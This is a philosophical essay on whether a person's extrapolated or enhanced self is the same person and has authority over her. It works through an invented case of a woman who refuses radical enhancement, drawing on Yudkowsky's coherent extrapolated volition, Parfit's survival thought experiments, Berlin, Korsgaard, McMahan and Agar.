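# Personal identity and the authority of an extrapolated self over the actual person

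## The refusing person and her extrapolated self

An extrapolated self is a hypothetical version of a person who knows more or reasons better than the person does now. Philosophers use extrapolated selves to work out what is good for someone, and some writers on artificial intelligence have proposed that a powerful machine should act on what these versions of people would want. Both uses raise the question of personal identity, whether the improved version is the same person as the actual one, and a question in ethics and political philosophy, whether the improved version's wishes bind the actual person.

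An invented case helps separate these questions. A clinic offers to raise Ruth's intellect far beyond the human range, an example of what philosophers call radical enhancement. Ruth reads the terms, can explain the risks and benefits back to the staff, and refuses. She likes her work and her friends, and she does not want a mind that would care little about them. The clinic also has a computer model of how Ruth makes decisions, which predicts that she would accept if she had more information and more time to think. In this example, the prediction is accurate.

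It is easy to confuse three figures in arguments about cases like this. The actual Ruth is the woman in the clinic, with her present knowledge, abilities and values. The extrapolated self is the hypothetical Ruth described in the prediction, who never exists unless someone simulates or creates her. The enhanced successor is the being who would leave the clinic after the procedure, and she exists only if the enhancement happens.

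The extrapolated self and the successor may differ a good deal. The extrapolated self might be only Ruth after a year of reading and reflection, with human abilities, while the successor would have an intellect that no human has had. The successor might regret the procedure that the extrapolated self favored, or she might be glad of it only because it gave her tastes that make her glad.

### Where extrapolated wishes come from

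The claim that a person can want something without knowing it is easier to accept with an example. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), begins with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B, although his decision is for box A. Fred would be happier on opening B and would regret choosing A. He wanted the box with the diamond all along, and would have asked for B had he known the diamond was there. Fred's extrapolated self differs from him only in having this one true belief, so people readily say that Fred wants box B without first imagining that self.

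Yudkowsky then asks Fred a harder question: what should the code of a benevolent AI look like? This Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence. He would need not just a single fact but whole disciplines, new skills, answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps more intelligence. Even a successful crash course would take years. Different events during those years would lead him to write different programs, and Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would recognize any of the later Freds, who would have given up many of his people's beliefs.

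The two examples differ in how we can check the extrapolation. Fred wants a diamond throughout the box example, so we can test the extrapolation by whether it picks box B, which has one. Once the extrapolation changes his abilities and values, his aim can change too, and there may be nothing left to check the result against. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, a study of interfering with people for their own good, the philosopher Nir Ben-Moshe relies on a similar contrast, taken from Gerald Dworkin, between mistakes about facts and mistakes about values. Interfering when someone is mistaken about facts is easier to defend because it leaves the person's own ends in place.

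An extrapolated self can have different values and still keep some link to the actual person. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred has decided to kill Steve. He tells himself that Steve is a danger to others, but the real cause is hatred, and Fred already believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky concludes that the killing is not part of Fred's volition. This is plausible largely because the altered Fred acts on a conviction that the present Fred holds.

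It is unclear which Fred Ruth resembles. If she had refused because she wrongly believed that the procedure would erase her memories, the staff could correct her and ask again. But she understands the offer, at least as well as a patient understands an operation, though she cannot know what thinking at that level would be like. The predicted yes must therefore come from something other than correcting a mistake. It may rest on reasoning that she cannot follow at present, or on caring less about the work and friends that were her grounds for refusing. If she also has a standing wish to understand more than she does, the yes has some basis in her present self, as the horror at murder has in Fred, but she may have no such wish.

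Yudkowsky wanted to help humankind as a whole, not only individuals like Fred. Under his proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a superintelligent AI would start from what humankind would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished ..." and had matured further together. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agree. As an ideal for the calculation to approximate, he imagined adding new knowledge to each person's mind, having her think for a year, and looking at her opinions after fifty years of growing up. A later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, imagines people who know everything the AI knows, think as fast as it does, and have perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. Nearly all of these improved people might agree that they don't want to become paperclips but still disagree about pizza toppings.

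CEV concerns humanity as a whole, so the version that fits Ruth is Personal CEV, Luke Muehlhauser and his pseudonymous co-author crazy88's term for the extrapolation of one individual. They treat it as a way of finding out, with reasonable but imperfect accuracy, what is good for someone, whereas philosophers who appeal to ideal advisers usually try to define what is good for someone. One reader, commenting under *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, thought that an extrapolated self whose experience far surpassed the human condition would obviously advise raising the ordinary human to its own level. Ruth's extrapolated self likewise says yes, but the reader did not consider that the ordinary human might object, as Ruth does.

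### Whether she is Ruth

In everyday speech, "the same person" can mean either numerical identity or similarity. If Ruth and her extrapolated self are numerically identical, they are one individual. Similarity is a matter of degree, and even two things that are exactly alike, such as two new coins, can still be two. Identity also does not require much similarity. In an example from the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2011), a woman of 50 is the same individual as the girl she was at 15, though she may resemble that girl in very few respects.

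The looser meaning causes trouble in arguments about enhancement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* explains that when we say someone has become a different person since her illness, we assume that she lived through it and changed. If Ruth's sister warns that Ruth "won't be the same person" after the procedure, she may mean that Ruth's character will change, which nobody at the clinic would deny. Or she may mean that Ruth will cease to exist and someone else will take her place. This second objection is much more serious, and it needs a theory to support it.

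The main theories concern persistence, or what makes some past or future being identical with a person who exists now. Psychological theories require a chain of mental links, in which later memories, beliefs and intentions arise in large part from earlier ones. Physical theories require the same body or the same living organism. Both apply directly to the enhanced successor. She would exist at the end of a process that began with Ruth, so one can ask how much of her mental life came from Ruth's and whether she is still the same animal, though theorists may disagree about the answers.

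The extrapolated self does not exist at any later date, and she has no mental states that could depend causally on Ruth's. Theories of persistence can be extended to her only by asking whether, if Ruth underwent certain changes, the resulting being would be Ruth. To answer that, one needs to know which changes are meant, and crazy88 and Muehlhauser draw a useful distinction. An extrapolated agent is what the original would be like after certain changes or experiences, so one can examine the steps that lead from Ruth to her. An idealized agent is a version of the original with certain perfections, such as unlimited speed of thought, and its description need not include any such steps.

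If the answer to the conditional question is yes, the extrapolated self is a way Ruth could be, much like "Ruth if she had gone to law school", and not a second individual. That would change if the simulation were detailed enough to be a person. Yudkowsky considered whether an AI might have to model people so finely that the models became people themselves. He thought approximate prediction could avoid this, though he allowed that a ban on sentient simulations might limit how accurately anyone could predict an individual. If the clinic's model became a person, the extrapolated self would be thinking on a computer while Ruth sat in the waiting room, and it would be natural to count them as two people, however closely the copy had matched Ruth at the start.

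### What authority adds

Here, one self has authority over another if its wishes determine what is good for the other or what may be done to it. Even the diamond case shows that knowing what is good for someone does not give a helper the right to decide for him. Yudkowsky lists several things a helper who knows where the diamond is could do: advise Fred to ask for box B, open both boxes and let him look, hand him box B, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let him make his mistake and learn from it. The helper knows the same thing in each case, but the options leave very different amounts of the decision to Fred.

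Many philosophers have expected identity to carry practical consequences of this sort. John Locke called "person" a forensic term, one concerning merit and punishment, and his critic Thomas Reid agreed that identity is "the foundation of all rights and obligations", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* recounts. In this tradition, I have reason for special concern about a future person only if that person will be me. But a reason for concern is weaker than a duty to obey. The girl of 15 has every reason to care how she will fare at 50, but it does not follow that her tastes at 50 should decide whom she sees or what she studies now.

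Better judgment does not by itself confer authority. In Cato Unbound (2006), the political philosopher David Estlund argued against the idea that economists should have extra votes because they know best. He called the inference from better judgment to authority the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund grants that some people know better than others what should be done, but denies that this gives them authority over anyone without a further principle connecting the two.

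Estlund was writing about fellow citizens, who are different people. In Ruth's case, the missing principle might be that the expert is Ruth herself, so nobody is bossing anybody. *Two Concepts of Liberty* (Berlin, 1958) attacks almost exactly this step. Berlin accepted that one person may know what is good for another who does not know it, and even that coercion may sometimes be for the other's benefit. What he called a "monstrous impersonation" is the further claim that the other has really chosen the thing, because he would choose it if he were something he is not, or not yet. The clinic would commit this impersonation if it told Ruth that she had already consented, but not if it told her that it was overriding her for her own good. Berlin's argument leaves open whether anything could ever justify overriding her on that ground.

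Ben-Moshe asks why Ruth should resent having her ideal self's values imposed on her any less than a stranger's. His answer depends on whether she could come to recognize that self's authority by deliberating from her present outlook, rather than through a blow to the head or some other nonrational conversion. If she could, interference is easier to justify, though it may still be wrong. His ideal self differs only modestly from the current self, having a fuller imagination or more coherent judgments. An extrapolated Ruth who thinks far faster than any human differs much more, and it is doubtful that the actual Ruth could reason her way to the same yes with the mind she has.

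### Four possible answers

Whether the extrapolated self is Ruth does not settle whether its wishes have authority over her, so there are four possible positions. The first is that the extrapolated self is Ruth and its wishes have authority. On this view, the extrapolated self's yes is Ruth's own better-informed answer, and her refusal resembles Fred's request for box A. Anyone who holds this view must explain why the comparison with Fred still holds when extrapolation changes Ruth's abilities and values, and why the view does not repeat Berlin's impersonation.

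One can also accept that the extrapolated self is Ruth but deny that it has authority over her. Ruth would then be refusing something that she would accept in other circumstances, as a cautious woman may turn down a job that she would take if she were bolder. Yudkowsky wrote that a CEV "has no moral authority" and that he would have no obligation to change his opinions to match it, though he was speaking of humanity's combined volition, not one person's. The diamond example is difficult for this position. If Ruth need not defer to a version of herself with better judgment, defenders of the position must still explain why we are strongly inclined to say that Fred should have box B.

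A third position is that the extrapolated self is a different person from Ruth but still has authority over her, as parents and legal guardians have over the people they decide for. This authority needs a basis other than identity, such as the extrapolated self being derived from Ruth's own psychology, or Ruth having accepted the arrangement beforehand. In a weaker version, the extrapolated self determines what is good for Ruth, but only Ruth decides what may be done to her.

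Finally, the extrapolated self may be a different person, with no authority over Ruth. Her yes is then expert testimony from an outsider, which Ruth can weigh like a good doctor's opinion and then decline to follow. Those who take this view need to explain at what point extrapolation produces a different person, because correcting one of Fred's beliefs surely doesn't turn him into someone else.

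## Parfit's thought experiments on survival

A psychological theory of persistence has to specify what counts as a mental link and how many links are needed. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gave the definitions that later writers usually start from. Ruth has a direct connection with herself last year if she remembers an experience she had then, carries out an intention she formed then, or still has a belief, desire or trait she had then. Psychological connectedness consists of such direct connections, and it comes in degrees. Parfit suggested that it is strong if at least half as many direct connections hold over a day as hold from day to day in the lives of nearly all actual people.

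Identity cannot consist in strong connectedness, because identity is transitive (if A is B and B is C, then A is C) and strong connectedness is not. On each day Parfit was strongly connected to himself the day before, but he had few direct links to himself twenty years earlier, although he was still the same person. He therefore defined psychological continuity as overlapping chains of strong connectedness. On the view he called the Psychological Criterion, a later person is Ruth if she is psychologically continuous with Ruth, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and it has not branched, meaning that nobody else is continuous with Ruth in the same way.

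Philosophers disagree about which causes are the right kind. A narrow version of the criterion accepts only the normal cause, which involves the survival of the brain. On that version, radical and unwanted changes produced by tampering with the brain would break the continuity of character. Wider versions accept any reliable cause, or any cause at all. Parfit thought the choice between these versions mattered little. He observed that someone with artificial eyes might not be "seeing" in the strict sense, but would have something just as good as seeing.

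Ruth's clinic could preserve continuity while destroying most of her connectedness. Suppose that it works in one-day stages, and that Ruth normally has 1,000 direct connections from one day to the next. Each stage keeps 80% of her remaining original connections and permanently replaces the rest with new memories and aims, so she enters the next stage with a full set. Of the 1,000 original connections, 800 remain after one stage, 640 after two, 512 after three, about 410 after four and about 107 after ten. Continuity holds throughout because each stage keeps 80% of the connections from the stage before. But after the fourth stage, fewer than half of the original connections remain, and the patient is no longer strongly connected to the original Ruth.

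The figures are invented, and Parfit set his threshold for a single day, not for a whole course of treatment. He also doubted that anyone could define "enough" precisely. He wanted distinctive connections to count for more than common ones, such as remembering how to speak English. A treatment that spared Ruth's English and arithmetic but removed her affection for her friends would therefore weaken her psychological connectedness more than a simple count of connections suggests.

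Parfit thought that losing psychological connections can matter even when continuity survives. Suppose you learn that in two days you will remember only what happens to you tomorrow. The chain of memory would be unbroken, but most people would be very sorry to lose everything before it. They would also mind ceasing to love the people they love, or losing the aims they care most about. But he did not think every loss was bad. He would have welcomed hypnosis that rid him of untidiness, laziness, a fear of flying, a nicotine habit and the memories of a wretched life. How much a future self matters to someone now depends on how closely connected they are, and also on what the person now thinks of that future self's features. Ruth expects to lose many connections, and she most dislikes that her successor would care little about Ruth's friends.

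### The Combined Spectrum

Parfit imagined a range of possible operations on himself, which he called the Combined Spectrum because both body and mind change along it. In the first case, the scientists do nothing, and the person who wakes up is plainly Parfit. In the next, they replace a few of his cells with cells that are not exact duplicates. The person who wakes up lacks some of Parfit's memories, seems to remember a little of the life of the film star Greta Garbo, and enjoys acting, which Parfit did not. As the scientists replace more cells in later cases, the patient resembles Garbo more. Near the far end, the woman who wakes up has only a few of his cells, a few of his habits and a few apparent memories that fit his past. In the last case, the scientists destroy his brain and body and build a copy of Garbo at age thirty out of new matter.

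It is implausible that Parfit survives in every case, because nothing connects him with the woman at the far end. It is also hard to believe that a sharp line somewhere in the row separates life from death, because neighboring cases differ only by a few cells and one small psychological change. No experiment could find such a line. Somewhere along the row a patient would wake up and deny being Parfit, but we would have no reason to trust her, since what she believes about who she is depends on which cells the scientists put in.

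Parfit concluded that in the middle of the row there is no answer to the question "Will that person be me?" Someone who knew which cells would be replaced and which psychological connections would remain would know everything there was to know. We already think this way about heaps of sand, since we don't suppose that a hidden fact settles whether nine grains make a heap. Parfit called this Reductionism about persons, the view that a person's continued existence consists only in certain physical and psychological facts.

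It takes another step to conclude that identity is not what matters. Weir (2024) presents that step in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*: if the continuities hold to a middling degree, we have to decide how much continuity to require before we call someone the same person, and because that decision will be partly arbitrary, nothing of practical importance could depend on it. If Ruth's successor falls in this middle range, Ruth would do better to ask which of her memories, aims and attachments the successor would have.

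A critic who believes in souls can maintain that there is a sharp line between surviving and not surviving. Parfit took this possibility seriously and described what would count as evidence for it. If a soul carried our mental lives, replacing much of the brain with dissimilar cells would make no difference until some critical point, at which the patient would abruptly become a stranger. He thought this very unlikely because memory and character depend on the brain.

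Other critics can accept that the middle cases have no answer and still reject the last step. There may be no exact moment at which a dying patient dies, but it matters a great deal whether she is alive. Identity might likewise matter greatly in the clear cases, even if it is indeterminate in the unclear ones. This reply seems right, but Parfit used the Combined Spectrum mainly to argue that identity can be indeterminate. To show that identity is not what matters, he relied on another case, in which he thought the question of who survives had a good answer.

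### Division

Parfit approached this case through easier ones. If surgeons moved his whole brain into the body of a twin whose brain had been fatally injured, he would survive, since getting a new body is only the extreme case of getting a new heart. People have also survived strokes and injuries that disabled one hemisphere, so he would apparently survive if surgeons transplanted half his brain and destroyed the other half.

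Parfit then imagines that he is an identical triplet. His body is fatally injured, and so are his two brothers' brains. Surgeons divide his brain and successfully transplant one half into each brother's body. Each man who wakes up believes that he is Parfit, seems to remember living Parfit's life and has Parfit's character.

If both transplants succeed, there are four possible outcomes. Parfit might survive as both men, but they could live on opposite sides of the world, forget each other, and meet years later for a game of tennis. It would be odd to insist that one person was playing against himself. He might survive as only the first man, or as only the second, but the two are exactly alike at the start, so nothing could make him one rather than the other. Or he might not survive at all. But each transplant would have saved him if the other had failed, and Parfit asked how a double success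 could be a failure.

Parfit decided that the best description is that neither man is him, and that this is nothing like ordinary death. His relation to each man contains everything it would have contained if that man had been the only survivor. Identity cannot be what matters, because he loses it here without losing anything worth caring about. He claimed that what matters is relation R, which is psychological connectedness, psychological continuity or both, with the right kind of cause. For this purpose he was willing to accept any cause.

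Personal identity is relation R plus uniqueness, which means that R holds between one person now and only one person later. If identity has great value, most of that value comes either from R or from uniqueness. But uniqueness depends on whether the surgeons in the next room succeed, which makes no difference to how Parfit is related to the man in this room. Parfit therefore concluded that most of the value comes from R. He allowed that a second survivor might make some difference. Both men would want to write the same book, and the woman he loved could not give each of them her undivided attention. But one could become a novelist and the other a philosopher, and he would have liked to be both.

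David Lewis counted people differently to try to show that identity and what matters in survival coincide. On his account, two people share Parfit's body before the operation, much as two roads can share a stretch before they fork, and each survives as one of the two men. Parfit replied that the first person's stage before the operation must be R-related to the second person's stage afterwards, because the two people share that earlier stage. So even on Lewis's count, the relation that matters holds between one person and another person's future.

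Bernard Williams drew a different lesson from branching, which was that whether a future person will be me must depend only on how he is related to me, not on what happens to anybody else. The Psychological Criterion breaks this rule, because the second transplant can stop the first man from being Parfit. A reader who finds the rule compelling may give up the criterion and still think that identity matters. But that reader still has to explain whether it would be rational to dread division as one dreads death. Parfit makes such dread hard to defend by comparing it to dreading a drug that doubles your years of life, except that in division the extra years run side by side.

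Parfit's division case bears on Ruth, even though she would have at most one successor, because it undermines an argument on each side. The clinic's staff might argue that Ruth has every reason to want the successor to exist, because the successor will be Ruth. Her sister might object that the procedure is as bad as dying, because the successor won't be Ruth. If Parfit is right, both are wrong to base their arguments on whether the successor is Ruth.

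### The Nineteenth-Century Russian

Parfit's cases so far are about what a person has reason to care about, but one of his later examples is about what one self may do to another. He first gave it in an essay, *Later selves and moral principles*, and repeated it in the book with small changes.

Parfit imagines a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise that she will refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that he regards his ideals as essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist and see the man asking for her consent as only a corrupted later self. She promises.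 In middle age, having lost his ideals, he asks her to revoke the document and tells her that he releases her from her promise.

Most people think that someone who receives a promise can always waive it if he is of sound mind. A smoker who makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes may be unable to waive the promise when he begs for one, but that is because craving clouds his judgment, and the Russian's judgment is clear. The promise is also no harder to waive because it was expressly about a change of mind. If a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and ignore any later order, and then orders a retreat, they should retreat. Parfit thought the wife could still regard herself as committed, because she made her promise to the young man, and the middle-aged man is not, in the relevant sense, the one who can release her. Her position would be like that of someone who promised a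 dying friend to help his children.

This way of speaking divides a life into successive selves where connectedness has greatly weakened, much as historians divide Russia's history into the Empire and the Soviet Union. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) stressed that his view of identity makes some conclusions about promises more plausible but does not entail any.

The comparison with the dying friend suggests that the story does not show the young man to have authority over the older one. A promise to help a dead man's children binds the person who made it, but it gives the dead man no say in how his children live, and if they grow up and decline the help, nobody may force it on them. The Russian's wife also does nothing *to* her husband; she only withholds a signature that the document leaves to her. If the young man had been an atheist and had made her promise to keep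 his older self out of church, her promise might give her a reason to plead with him, but hardly a right to physically stop him from going.

The example also persuades partly because readers sympathize with the young man's cause. In the essay he speaks only of "his later self", which becomes "his corrupted later self" in the book. If a young landowner feared that he might one day become generous, and made his wife promise to keep the estate from the peasants, far fewer readers would want her to refuse the kinder man he became.

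In *Parfit and the Russians*, Simon Beck (1989) argued that the story breaks one of Parfit's own rules. Parfit suggested that a person's promise can plausibly bind only his present self. If so, Beck objected, the young man cannot sign away land that a later self will inherit. If some twenty years have passed, the wife may also be a new self who no longer owes what the bride promised. Beck added that if the loss of the husband's ideals counts as a death, it would make her his widow, and so not the wife whose consent the document requires. If she is instead partly the same self, her husband is too, and he keeps some power to release her.

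A defender of the young man could answer that giving the land away binds nobody. Parents who give their money to charity leave their children less, but they don't commit them to anything. This answer works only if the land was his to give, but he had not yet inherited it. Even if it had been his, the answer would show only that an earlier self may sometimes dispose of property, not that it has general authority over a later self.

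Parfit's discussion of past desires elsewhere in the book supports the same conclusion. He imagined that he had worked and paid for fifty years to save Venice, and then stopped caring about the city because his taste in architecture had changed. He found it hard to believe that he would still have a reason to pay. When someone loses a desire because he has come to reject the ideal behind it, he can rationally ignore that desire, unless he regards his change of mind as a corruption. By this standard, the middle-aged Russian has no reason of his own to honor the young man's socialism. The Russian's case is good evidence that the wife's promise can outlast his request, but it gives little support to the claim that his earlier self has authority over him.

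Ruth could make a similar arrangement by asking her sister to promise not to help her get the rest of the treatment if a mild first treatment leaves her eager for it. Doctors and families face a related difficulty over advance directives. The promise would give Ruth's sister a reason to refuse, but no comparable promise supports the clinic's model, because nobody has promised anything to Ruth's extrapolated self.

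### Other theories applied to Ruth's successor

Suppose the clinic goes ahead, and the successor remembers Ruth's life but shares few of her aims. Whether the successor is Ruth depends partly on how the clinic did it.

On animalism, the view that each of us is a biological organism, the successor is Ruth so long as the same organism is alive, however different its mind. Ruth would therefore survive drugs, gene therapy or a modest implant, but not a procedure that copied her mind to a computer and destroyed her body. Animalism offers an attractive explanation of why we think that each of us was once a fetus and could one day be in a permanent vegetative state. It has more trouble with transplants. If surgeons moved Ruth's cerebrum to another body and kept the rest of her alive, animalism implies that Ruth would stay behind without a mind, and that the woman who remembered her life would be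 someone else who wrongly believed she was Ruth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David DeGrazia, who defends animalism, admits this difficulty but thinks it matters less in the world as we know it. The more serious problem for Ruth is that animalism requires so little for survival that she could learn the successor would be her and still have no idea whether to look forward to that life.

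People who believe in souls, or in a "further fact" of identity beyond body and mind, think there must always be a definite answer about whether a person survives. Weir describes a hemisphere upgrade, in which surgeons replace half your brain with silicon circuits. You know that someone will wake up with many of your traits, but you naturally ask whether that person will be you, and it seems that there can be no partial answer. If Ruth's soul stays with the successor, then the successor is entirely Ruth, and all of her pains and pleasures will be Ruth's, however much her values have changed. If the soul departs, the successor is a stranger. Ruth can't tell which would happen, and the successor's conviction that she is Ruth would not settle it. Weir uses this contrast to pose a dilemma for transhumanists. He thinks they need the further-fact view to explain why survival is worth having, and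 the reductive view to explain why uploading would provide it.

Marya Schechtman asks a different question, which is what makes certain actions, experiences and traits truly a person's own. On her narrative view, roughly, they are the person's own if they belong in the story by which she understands her life, provided the story makes sense and fits the facts. Ruth's successor might tell of a woman who loved her work, refused a strange offer, changed her mind and was later glad. If the clinic had enhanced Ruth by force, an honest story would have to include that, and the successor might see Ruth as a victim rather than as her own younger self. But the successor tells the story, and a sufficiently clever mind could probably fit almost any past into a coherent one. Ruth, who is deciding now, has no say in how it goes.

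Consent plays a larger part in Christine Korsgaard's reply to Parfit. She thinks he treats people too much as places where experiences happen. In her view, I am one person now because I have one body and have to decide what it will do. I am one person over time because careers, friendships and even healthy habits take time, and I cannot pursue them without identifying with the person who will carry them on. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard therefore gives special weight to what she calls authorial connections, the beliefs and desires a person has arrived at or endorsed for herself. "You are not a different person just because you are very different", she writes. She thinks it matters who brings the changes about. A coward who takes a pill because he wants to be brave may remain himself, but wholly external forces that changed him just as much would break the continuity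 that identity needs.

On this view, if Ruth chose enhancement, the successor could well be Ruth, even with a very different mind, but the same successor might not be Ruth if the clinic enhanced her against her will. The staff then could not defend the forced procedure by saying that the resulting woman would be Ruth and would be grateful, because overriding Ruth's refusal makes it doubtful that the woman would be Ruth. It is unclear how widely this argument applies. Korsgaard grants that it can be hard to tell changing oneself from being changed, as when someone changes drastically after a tragedy. And if Ruth agreed only to the first of ten stages, it is unclear whether she would be the author of the later ones, which a partly altered Ruth would choose.

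Jeff McMahan, in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, agrees with Parfit that identity is not what makes special concern for one's own future rational, and uses this to develop a theory of how strong a person's interests are. Ruth's present interest in a future good depends on how large the good will be and how strongly she is related to herself at that later time. McMahan gives no formula, but multiplying the two can illustrate the idea. If the successor would gain 100 units of well-being and her relation to Ruth has a strength of 41%, Ruth's present interest in that gain is worth 41. If Ruth could instead gain 50 units in an ordinary future to which she is related at 90%, her interest in that gain is worth 45. She could reasonably prefer the ordinary future, although the successor's life would go much better.

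McMahan disagrees with Parfit about copies. He counts a psychological connection only where both mental states occur in the same functioning brain, so Ruth would have no self-interested reason to care about a perfect replica. He also thinks self-interested concern can extend to a future in which all her memories and desires are gone. If scientists were going to wipe Ruth's mind clean while her brain stayed conscious, and then torture her body, she would still have reason to fear the torture. Continuity of consciousness alone seems to support much weaker concern, if any, for later benefits. Ruth might therefore have more reason to fear a successor's suffering than to look forward to the successor's joys.

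None of this lets the clinic discount Ruth's refusal. McMahan considers a man who has only one more day to live and will spend it in bed. His interest in living is very weak, but killing him painlessly would still seem seriously wrong, because it would fail to respect him as an autonomous person. Similarly, Ruth might have only a weak interest in her distant future, enhanced or not, and still have the right to decide about it. Asking her successor afterwards wouldn't help either. McMahan describes a woman born with spina bifida that her mother could have prevented. The condition shaped her career, marriage and values, and she may reasonably feel that without it she would have been someone else. It may never be rational for her, as an adult, to regret it. In the same way, an enhanced successor and an unenhanced Ruth might be equally content with how things turned out.

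### A self that exists only in a model

Parfit allowed the connections in relation R to have any cause, but the extrapolated self in the clinic's computer is only a prediction. It has no memories or intentions of its own, so relation R cannot connect Ruth to it. On Parfit's view, then, the extrapolated self is not one of Ruth's later selves, and it would be a mistake to tell her that one of her later selves has already accepted.

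Parfit did not discuss predictions of this kind, so applying his view to them extends it. If Ruth went through the changes in the model, and they resembled the four stages of treatment above, she would be 41% connected to the resulting person. That figure measures how much of her would remain in a life she might have, and it could help her decide whether to want that life. But it does not give her a reason now to care about someone who will never live it.

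A simulation detailed enough to be conscious would be different, because Ruth would have reason to care about it, perhaps almost as much as she cares about herself. It would resemble the replica in Parfit's example, in which a machine scans him and builds a copy on Mars while he goes on living on Earth. At first, the replica would be as closely connected to the man who was scanned as Parfit is to himself from one day to the next. Parfit does not settle whether such a copy could give Ruth instructions. He wondered whether, if he divided, one of the resulting people might do his duty while the other followed a tempting desire. He foresaw that they would quarrel over which of them got the duty, and he gave neither the right to assign it.

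Parfit's discussion of predictable changes of mind may be more useful to Ruth. He took from Thomas Nagel the example of a young man who loves risk and strong emotion and expects to value security and status in twenty years. Parfit thought it indefensible to ask the young man to give those future values, which he now thinks worthless, the same weight as his present ones. In choices that rest on values or ideals, Parfit held, a rational person gives priority to the ones she now accepts. He saw no need for an exception when the later self is wiser, because someone who really believes that the later view would be better justified has in effect already changed her mind. Ruth would therefore no longer be refusing if she trusted the model's prediction that she would say yes in this way, and she could go on acting on her own values if the prediction left her unmoved. Parfit was writing about changes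 that will happen, and it would be strange if a change that never happens had a stronger claim on her.

Parfit did find an argument for more humility appealing. Why should I assume that I am more likely to be right now than at some other time? He never fully resolved the question, but he noticed that if the argument works, it supports giving equal weight to the values of every well-informed and rational person, not only to those of one's other selves. An extrapolated Ruth would then deserve consideration because she is well informed, and so would an equally well-informed stranger.

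## Agar's argument that radical enhancement threatens identity

The philosopher Nicholas Agar asks whether improvement could itself make a person lose her identity, a question that Parfit's cases are not mainly about. His 2014 book *Truly Human Enhancement* calls an enhancement moderate when it raises an ability to a level within or close to what is possible for humans now, and radical when it goes far beyond that. Running a marathon in fifteen minutes or living for a thousand years would take radical enhancement. It does not matter to Agar whether the improvement comes from genes or a brain implant, according to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He admits that the boundary is vague, but he accepts some moderate enhancements and rejects clear cases of radical ones, such as the one Ruth's clinic is offering.

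### From memory to identity

In the book's fourth chapter, Agar argues that radical enhancement threatens identity through its effects on memory. He thinks it puts identity at risk in two senses. One is numerical identity, and the other is evaluative, concerning what makes a person's continued existence valuable to her, whether or not the future person is strictly the same individual. Agar assumes a psychological account of identity throughout. John Danaher, who summarized the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, breaks the argument into three premises.

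The first premise is that autobiographical memory, a person's memory of the events of her own life, helps make her who she is. She uses it to arrange her experiences and pick out the ones that mattered.

Agar holds that remembering is a kind of reconstruction. The brain keeps outlines of the past, called schemata, and fills them in at the moment of recall, using the person's current knowledge, skills and interests. Danaher suggests that to remember a morning's bike ride, he may need to know how to ride a bike and still care about riding. Agar gives the example of Ronald Reagan, who had Alzheimer's disease and reportedly forgot in his last years that he had been president. Agar speculates that the outlines of Reagan's memories of his presidency may have survived, but that he had lost much of the background knowledge he needed to fill them in.

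The third premise is that radical enhancement would change these resources too. An enhanced person could probably use recordings to look up anything in her past, but she might have a very different sense of what was worth remembering. Danaher was proud of having just cycled 120 kilometers, and he expects that a radically enhanced Danaher would think of the ride as we think of a walk in the park. Agar's own example is Anaplian, a woman in Iain M. Banks's novel *Matter* who leaves a society with sixteenth-century technology and acquires enormous strength and speed, the ability to sense radio waves, and a switch for turning off pain. Afterwards she cares less and less about who she used to be. She had other reasons to feel detached from her people, who were backward and patriarchal, but Agar thinks radical enhancement would tend to have the same effect on someone from a better society.

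Agar concludes from these premises that radical enhancement could, but need not, undermine identity, and that it would be wise to avoid the risk. He adds that people generally care more about their future than their past. If the enhanced Ruth shared this bias, she would be absorbed in her next project and have little reason to look back at the woman who once refused the procedure.

Danaher compares the warning to a game that someone plays against her future self. In his example, judged by what a person presently wants, smoking gives her 1 unit of value now but takes away 1 in the long run, for a total of 0. Abstaining gives her 0 now and 1 later, for a total of 1. Her addicted future self will instead gain 1 from a cigarette and lose 1 by going without, so she would be unwise to leave the decision to that self. Ruth would be equally unwise to rely on her successor to keep up her friendships,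 however capable the successor might be.

### Forgetting the past and losing interest in it

Reagan and Anaplian suffered different losses. Reagan apparently could not remember his presidency at all, whereas Anaplian remembers her youth but is indifferent to it. Danaher partly acknowledges this difference when he writes that enhanced people may no longer be able, "or, rather, willing", to reconstruct their memories.

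On the kind of theory that Agar assumes, someone remains numerically the same person if she is psychologically continuous with her earlier self, and losing interest in the past need not break that continuity. A retired surgeon who finds her student days boring is still the person who lived through them, and she could describe them if a grandchild asked. Even if she had forgotten them, she could still be psychologically continuous with the student. A fading interest in the past is therefore a weak reason to think that Ruth would not survive.

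Agar's argument is a better reason to think that Ruth would lose something she values. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, Agar (2014) writes that many of the experiences and achievements that matter most to us depend on human abilities. People care about Jane Austen's novels because of what they learn from them about human beings, and they love their families in distinctively human ways. A future without these things is less valuable to the person now deciding whether to have it.

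The successor's indifference to Ruth does not by itself give Ruth a reason to be indifferent in return. A dying mother can care how her baby's life will go although he will never remember her. Agar also needs to claim that the successor would no longer care about the things that made Ruth value her future. That is plausible in her case, because she refused enhancement for the sake of her work and her friends. *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* makes a similar point about people who think of certain relationships as part of who they are. They will find enhancement less attractive than an outsider would if it might change how they feel about those relationships.

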